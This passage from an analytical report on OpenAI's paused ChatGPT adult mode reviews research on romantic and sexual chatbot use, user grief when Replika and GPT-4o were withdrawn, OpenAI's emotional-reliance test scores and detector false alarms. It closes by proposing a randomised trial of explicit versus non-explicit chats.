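Many people also play romantic scenes without thinking of the chatbot as a lover, and someone can enjoy such a scene without missing the character afterwards. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of them. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68 percent of the sessions, but only 11.8 percent of the people surveyed described their relationship with the chatbot in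 romantic terms. These figures are not directly comparable because one counts sessions and the other counts people, and people willing to share their chats may be unusual. Still, romantic role-play was also common among users who said they came mainly for entertainment.

In the same survey, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing on average, but people who used them mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing. This fits the view that the purpose of a chat matters more than how intimate the text is, although the researchers did not compare sexual with non-sexual chats.

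Shen and colleagues reached a similar view of compulsive use. They sorted their Reddit entries into types of addiction:

- In escapist role-play (125 entries), people became absorbed in fictional worlds.
- In pseudosocial companionship (86 entries), they became emotionally attached to a chatbot as if it were a real person.
- In the "epistemic rabbit hole" (13 entries), they compulsively asked questions.

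Another 110 entries fell outside these counts. Across the whole set, 23 posts described compulsive sexual use. Because these posts were not strongly associated with any one type of addiction, the researchers treated sex as something people do with chatbots and not as a separate type. If sex created dependence mainly by creating a bond, the sexual posts would probably cluster among people attached to a companion.

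This is only weak evidence against the bonding theory, because there were only 23 posts and each was assigned only one main type. Someone whose sex life with a chatbot is part of a relationship may also write only about the relationship. Since everyone in the study already considered their use addictive, the study can't show how often explicit chats lead to addiction.

One post shows compulsive use with little sign of affection for the chatbot. While waiting to see a doctor, a user reinstalled a chatbot app, found a character who would torture them and spent 25 minutes on the scene. They enjoyed it, then felt guilty and sick and deleted the app. Adult mode might well have harmed this person, but more through a loss of self-control than through a need for the chatbot's emotional support.

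### What the surveys found

Brian Willoughby of Brigham Young University led two large American surveys of romantic and sexual AI use. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) describes the earlier one, which covered 2,969 adults. Nearly 19 percent had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, and about a third of those said the chats were sexually arousing. People who had such chats or used AI-generated pornography scored slightly higher on depression and slightly lower on life satisfaction, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, social media use and religious attendance.

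The effects were small, and depression may lead people to look for a chatbot partner. People who used romantic chatbots averaged about 50 minutes a week on them, so the typical user was not a heavy one. More importantly for adult mode, the reported results don't compare people whose chats were sexual with people whose chats were only romantic.

For the later survey, *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen percent often chatted with an AI that acted like a committed romantic partner, 13 percent often role-played romantically or sexually with an AI, and 8 percent often masturbated while talking to an AI companion. ChatGPT was the most common platform, although the survey doesn't show how much of the sexual use was on ChatGPT.

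The survey's four-point scale ran from "never" to "often", which the researchers believe meant at least once a month. Someone who talks to an AI girlfriend once a month is hardly dependent on it. The survey did not measure dependence.

The survey did find a lot of secrecy. Among regular users, 30 percent said their partner knew nothing about their use, and another 25 percent said their partner knew only part of it. Of the frequent users who were hiding something, 69 percent said it was important that their partner not learn the full extent. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found secrecy from a human partner in only 0.7 percent of posts and openness in 4.1 percent. The survey is probably closer to the truth, since people with a secret relationship have good reason not to post about it. But neither study shows that people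 hide sexual chats more than romantic ones, or that hiding them increases dependence.

To study relationship quality, Willoughby and colleagues compared the 9 percent who often both chatted and role-played with everyone else. They adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, and estimated how likely each group was to report a high-quality relationship:

| Reported outcome | Frequent users | Everyone else |
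|---|---|---|
| Highly stable relationship | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| High-quality communication | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| High satisfaction | 56.9% | 49.3% |

The researchers write that frequent use lowered the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46 percent, but that figure is the fall in the odds. The probability fell by about a third, from 42 to 28 percent, which is still a large difference.

The higher satisfaction is harder to explain if chatbots simply replace partners. It came only from satisfaction with physical intimacy, and frequent users also reported slightly more sex with their human partners. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that this is a "fragile satisfaction", because people can turn to a chatbot to avoid difficult conversations at home. A simpler explanation is that frequent users are more interested in sex generally. They also reported more masturbation and pornography use.

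The survey comes from two institutes with a stake in the subject. Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute aims to strengthen family, religion and other institutions, and the Institute for Family Studies aims to strengthen marriage and family life. In their report, they call love from a chatbot "counterfeit" and write in one heading that secret soulmates "decrease" the stability of relationships, although they acknowledge below it that the direction of the effect is unclear. The report is also inconsistent about the share of regular users who found it easier to talk about their feelings with an AI than with people, which is 68 percent in the summary and 88 percent in the main text.

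The data still have some value despite these problems, and the researchers published a result on satisfaction that didn't fit their argument. But the comparisons deserve more weight than the causal language around them.

### How selection could produce the same numbers

The difference in stability could arise even if AI companions had no effect on anyone's relationship. In a made-up example, 6,000 of 10,000 people with partners were already getting on badly with them before trying a chatbot. Of those 6,000, 20 percent would call their relationship highly stable, compared with 75 percent of the other 4,000. People in troubled relationships are also more likely to look for comfort elsewhere, so 12 percent of them become frequent users of an AI companion, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

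| | Frequent users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| From troubled relationships | 720 | 5,280 |
| From other relationships | 120 | 3,880 |
| Number reporting high stability | 234 | 3,966 |
| Share reporting high stability | 28% | 43% |

These shares are almost the same as those in *Secret Soulmates*, even though the chatbots in the example had no effect on anyone's relationship. Adjusting for age or education would not remove the gap, because neither measures how well each couple got on beforehand.

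The example relies on a strong selection effect, with troubled people four times as likely as others to become frequent users. If they were only twice as likely, at 8 percent against 4 percent, the shares would be about 34 and 43 percent. Selection would then explain more than half of the gap in the survey, and chatbots might be responsible for some of the rest.

The same problem would affect a survey that found more dependence among people who have explicit chats. People who form intense attachments easily may be more likely both to want a sexual relationship with a chatbot and to become dependent on one that never mentions sex. Adjusting for loneliness would not be enough, because loneliness doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 users of AI companions. Greater loneliness went with more reported intimacy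 with the companion among people who tend to keep others at a distance, but with less among people who are generally secure in their relationships.

Selection could also hide a real effect. If most people who have explicit chats want only something like pornography, the group's overall rate of dependence may be low, and a survey could miss any harm the chats do to the minority who bond with the chatbot.

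### Whether the bond comes from romance or sex

*Understanding Human-Chatbot Romance* (Ebner and Szczuka, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two. It examined which traits went with a more intense relationship among 92 people with chatbot partners. Romantic fantasy explained the most variation in intensity. Seeing the chatbot as humanlike and having an avoidant attachment style (unease with closeness) also contributed. Neither loneliness nor sexual sensation seeking (the desire for new and exciting sexual experiences) significantly predicted intensity.

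That result favours romance over sex as the source of the bond, but 92 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of either loneliness or sexual interest. All of them already had a chatbot partner, so loneliness might have led them to start the relationship without affecting how intense it became. Romantic fantasy is also fairly similar to the intensity it is supposed to explain. Someone who daydreams about marrying a chatbot will probably call the relationship intense, but is not necessarily dependent on it.

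Some users describe sex as part of what attached them to a chatbot. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in intimate relationships with chatbots, most of them young women from a Chinese social media community. In nine interviews, the researchers found sexually explicit exchanges that deepened the user's attachment, trust or sense of vulnerability. In 20, they found that romantic language and gestures, such as a staged proposal, had built intimacy.

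The nine interviews are good evidence that sex with a chatbot can be a form of bonding. They can't show how often it is, because the researchers counted only erotic exchanges that served the relationship, not those that were just entertainment. They also recruited only people who already had a relationship with a chatbot, which excluded anyone who used one purely as pornography.

One of these users described a content filter interrupting an intimate conversation as "like having a chaperone suddenly kick down the bedroom door". The filter disturbed a relationship she already had and did not turn the chatbot back into a neutral tool for her. The reaction to Replika's removal of erotic role-play suggests she was not unusual.

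Questionnaires can make it even harder to tell sex and attachment apart. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a scale for measuring bonds with AI whose romance items include starting sexual conversations. People who have explicit chats therefore score higher partly by definition, so a study using the full scale would find a link between sex and bonding even if sex had no effect on how people felt. The paper does treat romance as a separate dimension and notes that a bond can be meaningful without it.

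The most striking description of dependence comes from Chen and Hiniker's study and is not about sex. A 20-year-old woman said that trying to live without her AI companion "feels like taking drugs". She missed having someone to tell when she came across something fun or good to eat. Another woman skipped classes and stopped studying for exams to chat. Of the seven participants who broke up with their companions, five later went back.

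Most participants in the same study thought the relationship had been good for them, and several said they had learned to talk about their feelings. One woman said her companion's encouragement had given her the confidence to make friends when she started college. A man stopped taking his anxiety medication and quit therapy because he felt so much better. He considered this a success, though a doctor might have disagreed.

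We can't tell from these 16 people how common either outcome is. They were also looking back on their relationships, even in the diary part of the study, where they picked out key moments from old chats. The published quotations probably understate the role of sex, because Chen and Hiniker chose not to quote explicit experiences word for word. Still, several participants became strongly attached or struggled to leave for reasons that had nothing to do with sex. They wanted a reply at any hour, constant reassurance and someone to tell about their day.

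### The missing trial

No published randomised trial appears to compare explicit with non-explicit chat. Kirk and colleagues instead varied how warm the chatbot was, and Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion chatbot with word games. Trials like these can show whether a chatbot affects people, but not whether sexual content changes the effect.

Researchers can at least change what people talk about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial that used the same topic conditions as the OpenAI and MIT trial. Emotional support made up 43.1 percent of conversations among people assigned personal topics and 9.6 percent among those who could talk about anything. More than half of the personal group's conversations were still mainly about something else. No group was assigned sex as a topic.

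## What happened when users lost intimate chatbots

Two companies have taken intimate chatbots away from people who were attached to them. In February 2023, the maker of Replika removed sexual role-play from its AI companion, and in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many people's ChatGPT companions. Users were so distressed that both companies partly reversed their changes. These episodes suggest what might have happened if OpenAI had launched adult mode and later tried to withdraw it, though neither was a controlled experiment.

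### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika's parent company, Luka, sold erotic role-play as part of a $19.99 monthly subscription. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

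Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play everywhere, not just in Italy, without warning its users. Companions that used to flirt now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why or how long it would last, and some wrote that they were in crisis. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companions, including erotic role-play. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were".

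The Italian order was about children, not adults' dependence on the app. OpenAI's age prediction mistook many minors for adults, so a regulator worried about those minors might also have forced the company to withdraw adult mode from adults who had grown attached to it.

### What the forum posts can show

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard Business School study, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. It used software to classify the mood of each post and to search for phrases such as "I feel alone" and "I want to die". Such phrases appeared in 4 of 3,072 posts (0.13 percent) before Replika removed erotic roleplay and in 63 of 9,721 (0.65 percent) afterwards. The fivefold rise is unlikely to be chance, but it started from only four posts. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, so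 after the removal they were about five times as common as posts containing those phrases.

Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The negative mood lasted nearly a month. The researchers found no comparable shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the change well.

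The researchers also read some of the posts themselves. Of 100 that the software had classed as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. They then read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, so this kind of software evidently picks up many posts that don't. Of those 34, 32 blamed the changes to Replika.

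Forum posts also overrepresent people who are upset. The number of posts per day quadrupled after the removal, and a user who didn't mind the change had little reason to write. The sample came from 3,784 people, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users. Some posters may have written "I want to die" as an exaggeration, and the hotline links may have prompted more talk about mental health. The posts are good evidence that the removal badly upset some users, but they can't show how many, or whether those users had been emotionally dependent.

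De Freitas and colleagues also ran several smaller studies. In one, 101 Replika users rated themselves as closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. In another, 120 users imagined losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each one out of 100. Replika averaged 64, below a pet (75) but above a favourite game character (55) or brand (47). Replika stood out for the grief these users expected but not for the disappointment, which they expected to be about the same if they lost a favourite app or car. Both groups came from Replika's online communities, and its chief executive helped to recruit the second, so they were probably more devoted than most users.

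### Whether users mourned the sex or the personality

Some users complained about sex, while others described a companion who no longer seemed to be the same person. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), some felt "sexually rejected" and others said their companions had been "lobotomized". Users quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) called their companions "cold" and "hollow".

Several findings suggest that the companion's personality mattered a great deal to users. Only subscribers had erotic role-play, but De Freitas and colleagues note that the update apparently affected free users too, because people reported changes in their Replika's personality. In an experiment with 320 users of various AI companions, the researchers asked some to imagine an update that made their companion cold and uninterested in spending time with them. The scenario didn't mention losing sex, but this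 group rated how much they expected to mourn at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 among those who imagined no change.

In a further experiment, participants imagined an update that removed nothing but made their companion more capable and left it in love with more than 600 other users. Their mourning scores averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change. This kind of jealousy makes sense only if people see the chatbot as a partner.

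Sex still mattered, since people in another of the experiments thought that removing erotic role-play changed who the companion was more than removing its facial expressions did. Replika users also lost erotic role-play and saw their companions' personalities change at the same time, because a companion that suddenly deflected sexual advances was both refusing sex and acting out of character. To separate the two effects, Luka would have had to remove erotic role-play from some companions while keeping them affectionate, and make others cold while keeping the erotic role-play.

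The most likely explanation is that many users were mourning a partner, and that sex was part of how they recognised that partner. Subscribers who wanted only pornography also lost something, but they were probably more likely to ask for a refund than to grieve.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying users. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

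The two weeks' notice did not prevent another wave of grief. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese user who made a funeral video for GPT-4o, which she called "he". She said the model had asked her to think of its successor as their child.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or similar tasks. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others were angry mainly because OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may express more grief in public than they feel.

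Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31 percent cited its style or the quality of its responses, and 29 percent cited users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

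*My Boyfriend is AI*, a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 27 percent of discussions were about model updates and loss. One member was grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5".

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o and two newer, smaller models. An AI judge scored all three between 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10 for empathy. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but somewhat worse at avoiding harmful advice. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

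The test did not include the full GPT-5, and a scripted conversation can't reproduce months of shared history. The judge also ran on the researchers' own assessment platform. If the result is right, users missed GPT-4o's particular character more than its empathy, which would resemble what happened at Replika. The model they mourned would also have been worse at noticing when a user was in danger.

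### Strong attachment without adult mode

ChatGPT had no adult mode either time OpenAI removed GPT-4o, yet some users mourned the model as a friend or partner. Strong bonds can therefore form without explicit content, which weakens the case for treating sex as the cause of emotional dependence. This also supports the argument that, to be consistent, OpenAI should examine ordinary companionship just as closely.

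But some of the people who mourned GPT-4o had probably had explicit chats with it, regardless of OpenAI's rules. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that ranks erotic and romantic role-play among the most common uses of ChatGPT.

There is also some evidence that losing the sexual chatbot hurt users more, as one would expect if sex deepens attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a comparison of Reddit posts after the two updates. Posts after Replika removed erotic role-play showed more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion completely than posts after the switch to GPT-5.

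However, the two groups of users were already different. Replika's users had chosen an app built for companionship, and they rated their companion as closer than a close friend. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o within days, whereas Replika's users waited seven weeks. Any of these differences could explain why Replika's users reacted more strongly, even if sex added nothing to the bond. But the GPT-4o case can't rule out that sex adds risk.

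### Why a launch is hard to reverse

Suppose OpenAI had launched adult mode in early 2026 and found a year later that explicit chats made some users dependent. Turning it off would probably hurt those users most, while leaving it on would prolong their dependence and put new users at risk. A delay is easier to undo than a launch, since OpenAI could still release the feature if the chats proved safe, which supports the advisers' case for waiting.

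The best evidence on withdrawals in general comes from Do and colleagues, who catalogued 30 cases in which a company changed, restricted or shut down an AI companion. For 19 of them, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for wider trends. Immediately after a change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 percent on average. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12 percent, though the margin of error includes no rise.

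The type of change made a clearer difference. After a company removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression, relative to their starting level, were about 46 percent higher than after other changes. The researchers put both the Replika removal and the loss of GPT-4o in this more serious category. Their figures describe language in posts, not suicides or diagnoses. The researchers mostly chose cases in which users had visibly objected, so the averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update.

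*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez et al., 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. The reactions resembled grief after a breakup, but the evidence did not establish that users had a clinical disorder.

A company can reduce the distress users feel when they lose a chatbot. In Do's study, loneliness rose less when the company offered practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, particularly among the more attached. In the Harvard experiment on cold companions, the option to go back to the old version cut expected mourning from 51 to 39, which was still more than twice the level among people whose companion had not changed.

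Letting users go back to an intimate chatbot is an awkward remedy for dependence, because it restores what they depend on. If OpenAI had withdrawn adult mode but let existing users keep it, as Luka eventually did with its own chatbot, it would have protected new users without helping those who were already dependent.

Grief over a chatbot doesn't show that having it was harmful, since people also mourn dogs without wishing they had never owned them. If a company could never launch anything that users might miss, it could hardly launch anything good. *"Death" of a Chatbot* also argues that ending such a connection is often essential. OpenAI did eventually retire GPT-4o, so withdrawing a chatbot is possible, though painful.

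But adult mode would have exposed users to loss even if OpenAI had never meant to withdraw it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to "product sunsetting", when a company retires its product, among the traits that could make AI companions harmful. OpenAI regularly replaces its models, and each replacement could change the personality of a user's chatbot partner. To avoid that, OpenAI would have to keep old models running for as long as people were attached to them, including models that were worse at detecting when a user was in danger.

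## What OpenAI measures and what its promised research would need to show

When OpenAI halted adult mode, it promised "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding about the product, according to The Next Web. It also cited a lack of "empirical evidence". The press quotes only those two words, and its paraphrases of the rest differ. Engadget reported that there was not yet enough evidence, while The Blaze and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* reported that there was none. Some evidence existed by then, including the trial OpenAI had run with MIT, but nobody had compared explicit chats with ordinary ones.

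It isn't clear what the research would study. Read literally, the statement describes attachment as a cause, so researchers would study what happens to people who are attached to ChatGPT. The Blaze's paraphrase describes attachment as a possible effect of explicit chats. OpenAI would have to study both, because an increase in attachment would not by itself be harm, and attached users might be doing badly for reasons unrelated to explicit chats.

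OpenAI did not say how it would do the research, how long "long-term" meant, what result would be good enough for a launch or whether it would publish anything. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have specified any of these. The missing threshold matters most, because without one OpenAI could interpret almost any result as good enough.

OpenAI has kept working on mental health in the meantime, but mostly on how its models reply. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents an open test built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, who helped define good responses in realistic conversations. Because the test grades responses, a model could get full marks while its users grew steadily more dependent.

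### How many users seem attached

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In September 2026, the company put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. At the 2025 rate, 1.8 million of them would show such signs in a given week.

The rate may well have changed, because OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT's default model several times. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved and its users behaved differently.

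OpenAI's internal guide to these conversations comes close to describing dependence. It separates healthy use from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. But the published figure of 0.15 percent covers "potentially heightened" attachment, which is looser. It might include a woman who tells ChatGPT that nobody else understands her, whether she has dropped all her friends or just had a row with one.

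If the attached users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would show signs of attachment (0.03% of messages divided by 0.15% of users). They probably send more than average, which would make the share lower. Most of their messages therefore look ordinary, and some dependent users may never write anything revealing. For example, a man who asks ChatGPT forty times a day whether his emails sound all right may be unable to cope without it, even though he only writes to it about emails.

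### The emotional-reliance test

OpenAI publishes a safety document called a system card with each major model. Since October 2025, these cards have included a test of emotional reliance. In the original version, the tested model responded to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which the user showed signs of such reliance. Another AI model graded whether each response broke OpenAI's policies, and the score was the share that did not. OpenAI reported that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976.

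In one of OpenAI's examples of the kind of answer it wants, a user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks him, says it is there to add to the good things people give him, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

Human experts found 42 percent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance, whereas the automated scores imply a fall of about 95 percent between the two versions of GPT-5. These comparisons start from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but the automated scores make the problem look closer to solved. The experts also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time when they rated responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, so clinicians haven't settled the standard that the AI grader is meant to reproduce.

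OpenAI later made the test harder. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes conversations in which simulated users adapt to the model's replies as they try to get it to break the rules. The score is now the share of all the model's messages that follow the rules, because some failures appear only after a long exchange. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an August update, uses the same method.

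| System card | Type of test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 (August) | 0.507 |
| October 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 (October) | 0.976 |
| July 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 |
| July 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 |
| July 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 |
| July 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 | 0.915 |
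| July 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 0.989 |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.961 |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.965 |

OpenAI cautions against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations change. So GPT-5.6 Sol is not necessarily worse than the October version of GPT-5. Comparisons within the July card are fairer, and GPT-5.5 did worse there than the model before it, so newer models are not automatically safer in this respect. These are also not the current ChatGPT's scores, because OpenAI has released several models since August, the latest described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

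A small failure rate per reply can add up over a conversation. A score of 0.953 means that about one reply in 21 breaks the rules. If each reply carried that risk independently, 62 percent of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation. The true share is probably lower, because violations tend to cluster. OpenAI also deliberately tests hard cases, so none of these figures apply to ordinary use.

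### The scores for teenagers

In August 2026, OpenAI published separate test scores for users under 18 for the first time. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported in September that the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. OpenAI also trains its models not to play romantic roles with teenagers.

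OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card dated 7 October, accompanied an update that gave free users GPT-6 Luna. According to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, the new Luna scored 0.734 on emotional reliance among under-18s, down from 0.927 for its predecessor. The 0.927 matches the figure in OpenAI's August card. If OpenAI graded both models in the same way, the share of failing responses rose from about 7 to 27 percent. A change in the grader or the test conversations could account for part of that, but OpenAI should explain a rise this large.

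Outside testers were also critical of the teen version. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) rated it an "unacceptable risk", based on more than 4,000 prompts tried before and after its launch. Its refusals of explicit sexual role-play held up, but other protections failed and some got worse. Evidently OpenAI can prevent explicit chats and still have trouble with the rest of a chatbot's behaviour.

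### What the test leaves out

The emotional-reliance test grades the model's replies but does not measure what happens to the people who read them. If a man confided in ChatGPT every night for a year and it kindly suggested each time that he ring his sister, the model would score 1.0 even if he never rang her.

Adult mode would also make responses harder to grade. OpenAI's September card says that its models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. If a chatbot playing a lover says that it belongs to the user alone, a grader has to decide whether the line is part of the fiction or breaks the rule. OpenAI would have to write rules for such cases before the score meant much, and its choice of rules could change the score a lot without changing anything for users.

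OpenAI does have some information from real use. In the GPT-5.1 system card, it distinguished measurements of live conversations from tests on conversations closer to a worst case. For the August 2026 update, it reported no increase in undesirable responses on emotional reliance during "online experimentation", which at software companies usually means giving different versions to different users. Here too OpenAI was counting responses, but a company that can run such experiments could also ask the users in them how often they had seen their friends that week.

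### Why a detector would raise so many false alarms

Software that monitors adult mode users for dependence would probably flag many who aren't dependent. Dependence is probably rare, and when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct identifications.

Take a million users and suppose that 1,500 of them, or 0.15 percent, are dependent. This borrows OpenAI's rate for possible attachment, so it is only an illustration. Suppose also that a detector is right 95 percent of the time, both about dependent users and about everyone else:

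| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent (1,500) | 1,425 | 75 |
| Not dependent (998,500) | 49,925 | 948,575 |

The detector flags 51,350 people, and fewer than 3 percent of them are dependent. That share is low because the 5 percent error rate applies to a very large group. For even half of the flagged users to be dependent, the detector would have to correctly classify 99.86 percent of the people who are not dependent.

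OpenAI acknowledges the general point in a footnote to its estimate, comparing the problem to testing for a rare disease. If 0.15 percent is the share of users its system flagged, the system can't have wrongly flagged more than that, which is a far smaller share than in the example.

That still leaves room for large errors. Suppose that only 500 in a million users were seriously attached, and that the system found 400 of them and wrongly flagged 0.11 percent of the rest. It would flag about 1,500 people, matching the published rate, but nearly three quarters of them would be flagged wrongly. Or the system might be quite precise but miss most attached users, in which case the true number would be higher than 1.8 million. OpenAI doesn't say how often its system makes either kind of error.

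A second check can remove most of the false positives. If the 51,350 flagged users in the first example then took an equally accurate test whose mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, about 3,850 would still be flagged, and 35 percent of them would be dependent. A short interview might work as the second test, but having two AI models read the same messages would not work, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

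The harm from false alarms depends on how OpenAI responds to them. Suggesting a break to 50,000 people who don't need one is a small nuisance, but cutting them off from a partner they are happily attached to could do harm. The false alarms also mean that OpenAI can't rely on its detector to count dependent users in its research, so it has to ask people.

### A trial of explicit chats

The missing study is a randomised trial in which some adults have explicit chats and others have equally warm chats without sex. OpenAI could recruit adults who had proved their age, wanted access to explicit chats and agreed to be assigned by chance to one of three groups:

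- The explicit group gets a chatbot that can play a lover and carries on when a scene turns sexual.
- The warm group gets the same character with the same affection and memory, but the scene fades out before it becomes explicit.
- The ordinary group keeps ChatGPT as it is.

Comparing the explicit group with the warm group shows how much sexual content adds to dependence. Comparing it with the ordinary group shows what would happen to dependence if OpenAI launched adult mode. If the explicit and warm groups became equally dependent, and more so than the ordinary group, sexual content would not be the problem, but adult mode would still do harm. OpenAI could then sell explicit stories without letting ChatGPT play the user's lover.

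Keeping the two chatbots equally warm will be difficult. Some Replika users felt rejected when their companions refused sex, so a blunt refusal would make the chatbot that refuses seem colder. Fading out before the sex, as older films did, should reduce warmth less. Raters who don't know which group a conversation came from could check the non-sexual parts for warmth, and the researchers could adjust the models with steering vectors, as Kirk and colleagues did.

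The researchers should also keep the models fixed throughout the study. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. An update halfway through could upset the people most attached to the chatbot, and the researchers could mistake that distress for an effect of the explicit chats.

Participants will know which group they are in, and some who aren't given explicit chats will find them elsewhere. The researchers should still count these people in their assigned groups, since those who go looking are unlikely to be typical, but this will shrink the measured difference between groups. If 30 percent of the warm group had explicit chats on other services, and those chats had the same effect, the measured difference would be 70 percent of the true one, and the trial would need about twice as many people to detect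 it.

The main outcomes should be emotional dependence, measured with a questionnaire such as the one in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and time spent with other people. Dependent users may deceive themselves, so it would help to have evidence besides their own answers. The researchers could ask everyone to stop using the chatbot for a week in the middle of the trial and record how many came back early. With the participant's permission, they could also ask a partner or friend whether they had seen less of the participant. Asking a partner or friend wouldn't work for people who keep their use secret, who may be the most at risk.

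Earlier trials lasted five weeks at most. Six months of access would give a habit time to form. The researchers should also contact people again one and three months after access ends, because attachment and dependence would look the same on the last day. Someone who is sad for two weeks and then fine was attached to the chatbot, while a person who still can't sleep without it three months later, or has paid for a replacement and stopped going out, was probably dependent on it.

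People outside OpenAI should hold and analyse the data, with the main outcomes publicly fixed in advance and the right to publish whatever they find. The August 2026 mental health evaluation by Transluce, a research organisation, is a partial precedent. Transluce received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots, and ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from various companies. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. That weakness is a concern for adult mode, which would consist largely of role-play. But Transluce studied suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, not emotional dependence, which simulated users can't develop.

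### How many people it would need

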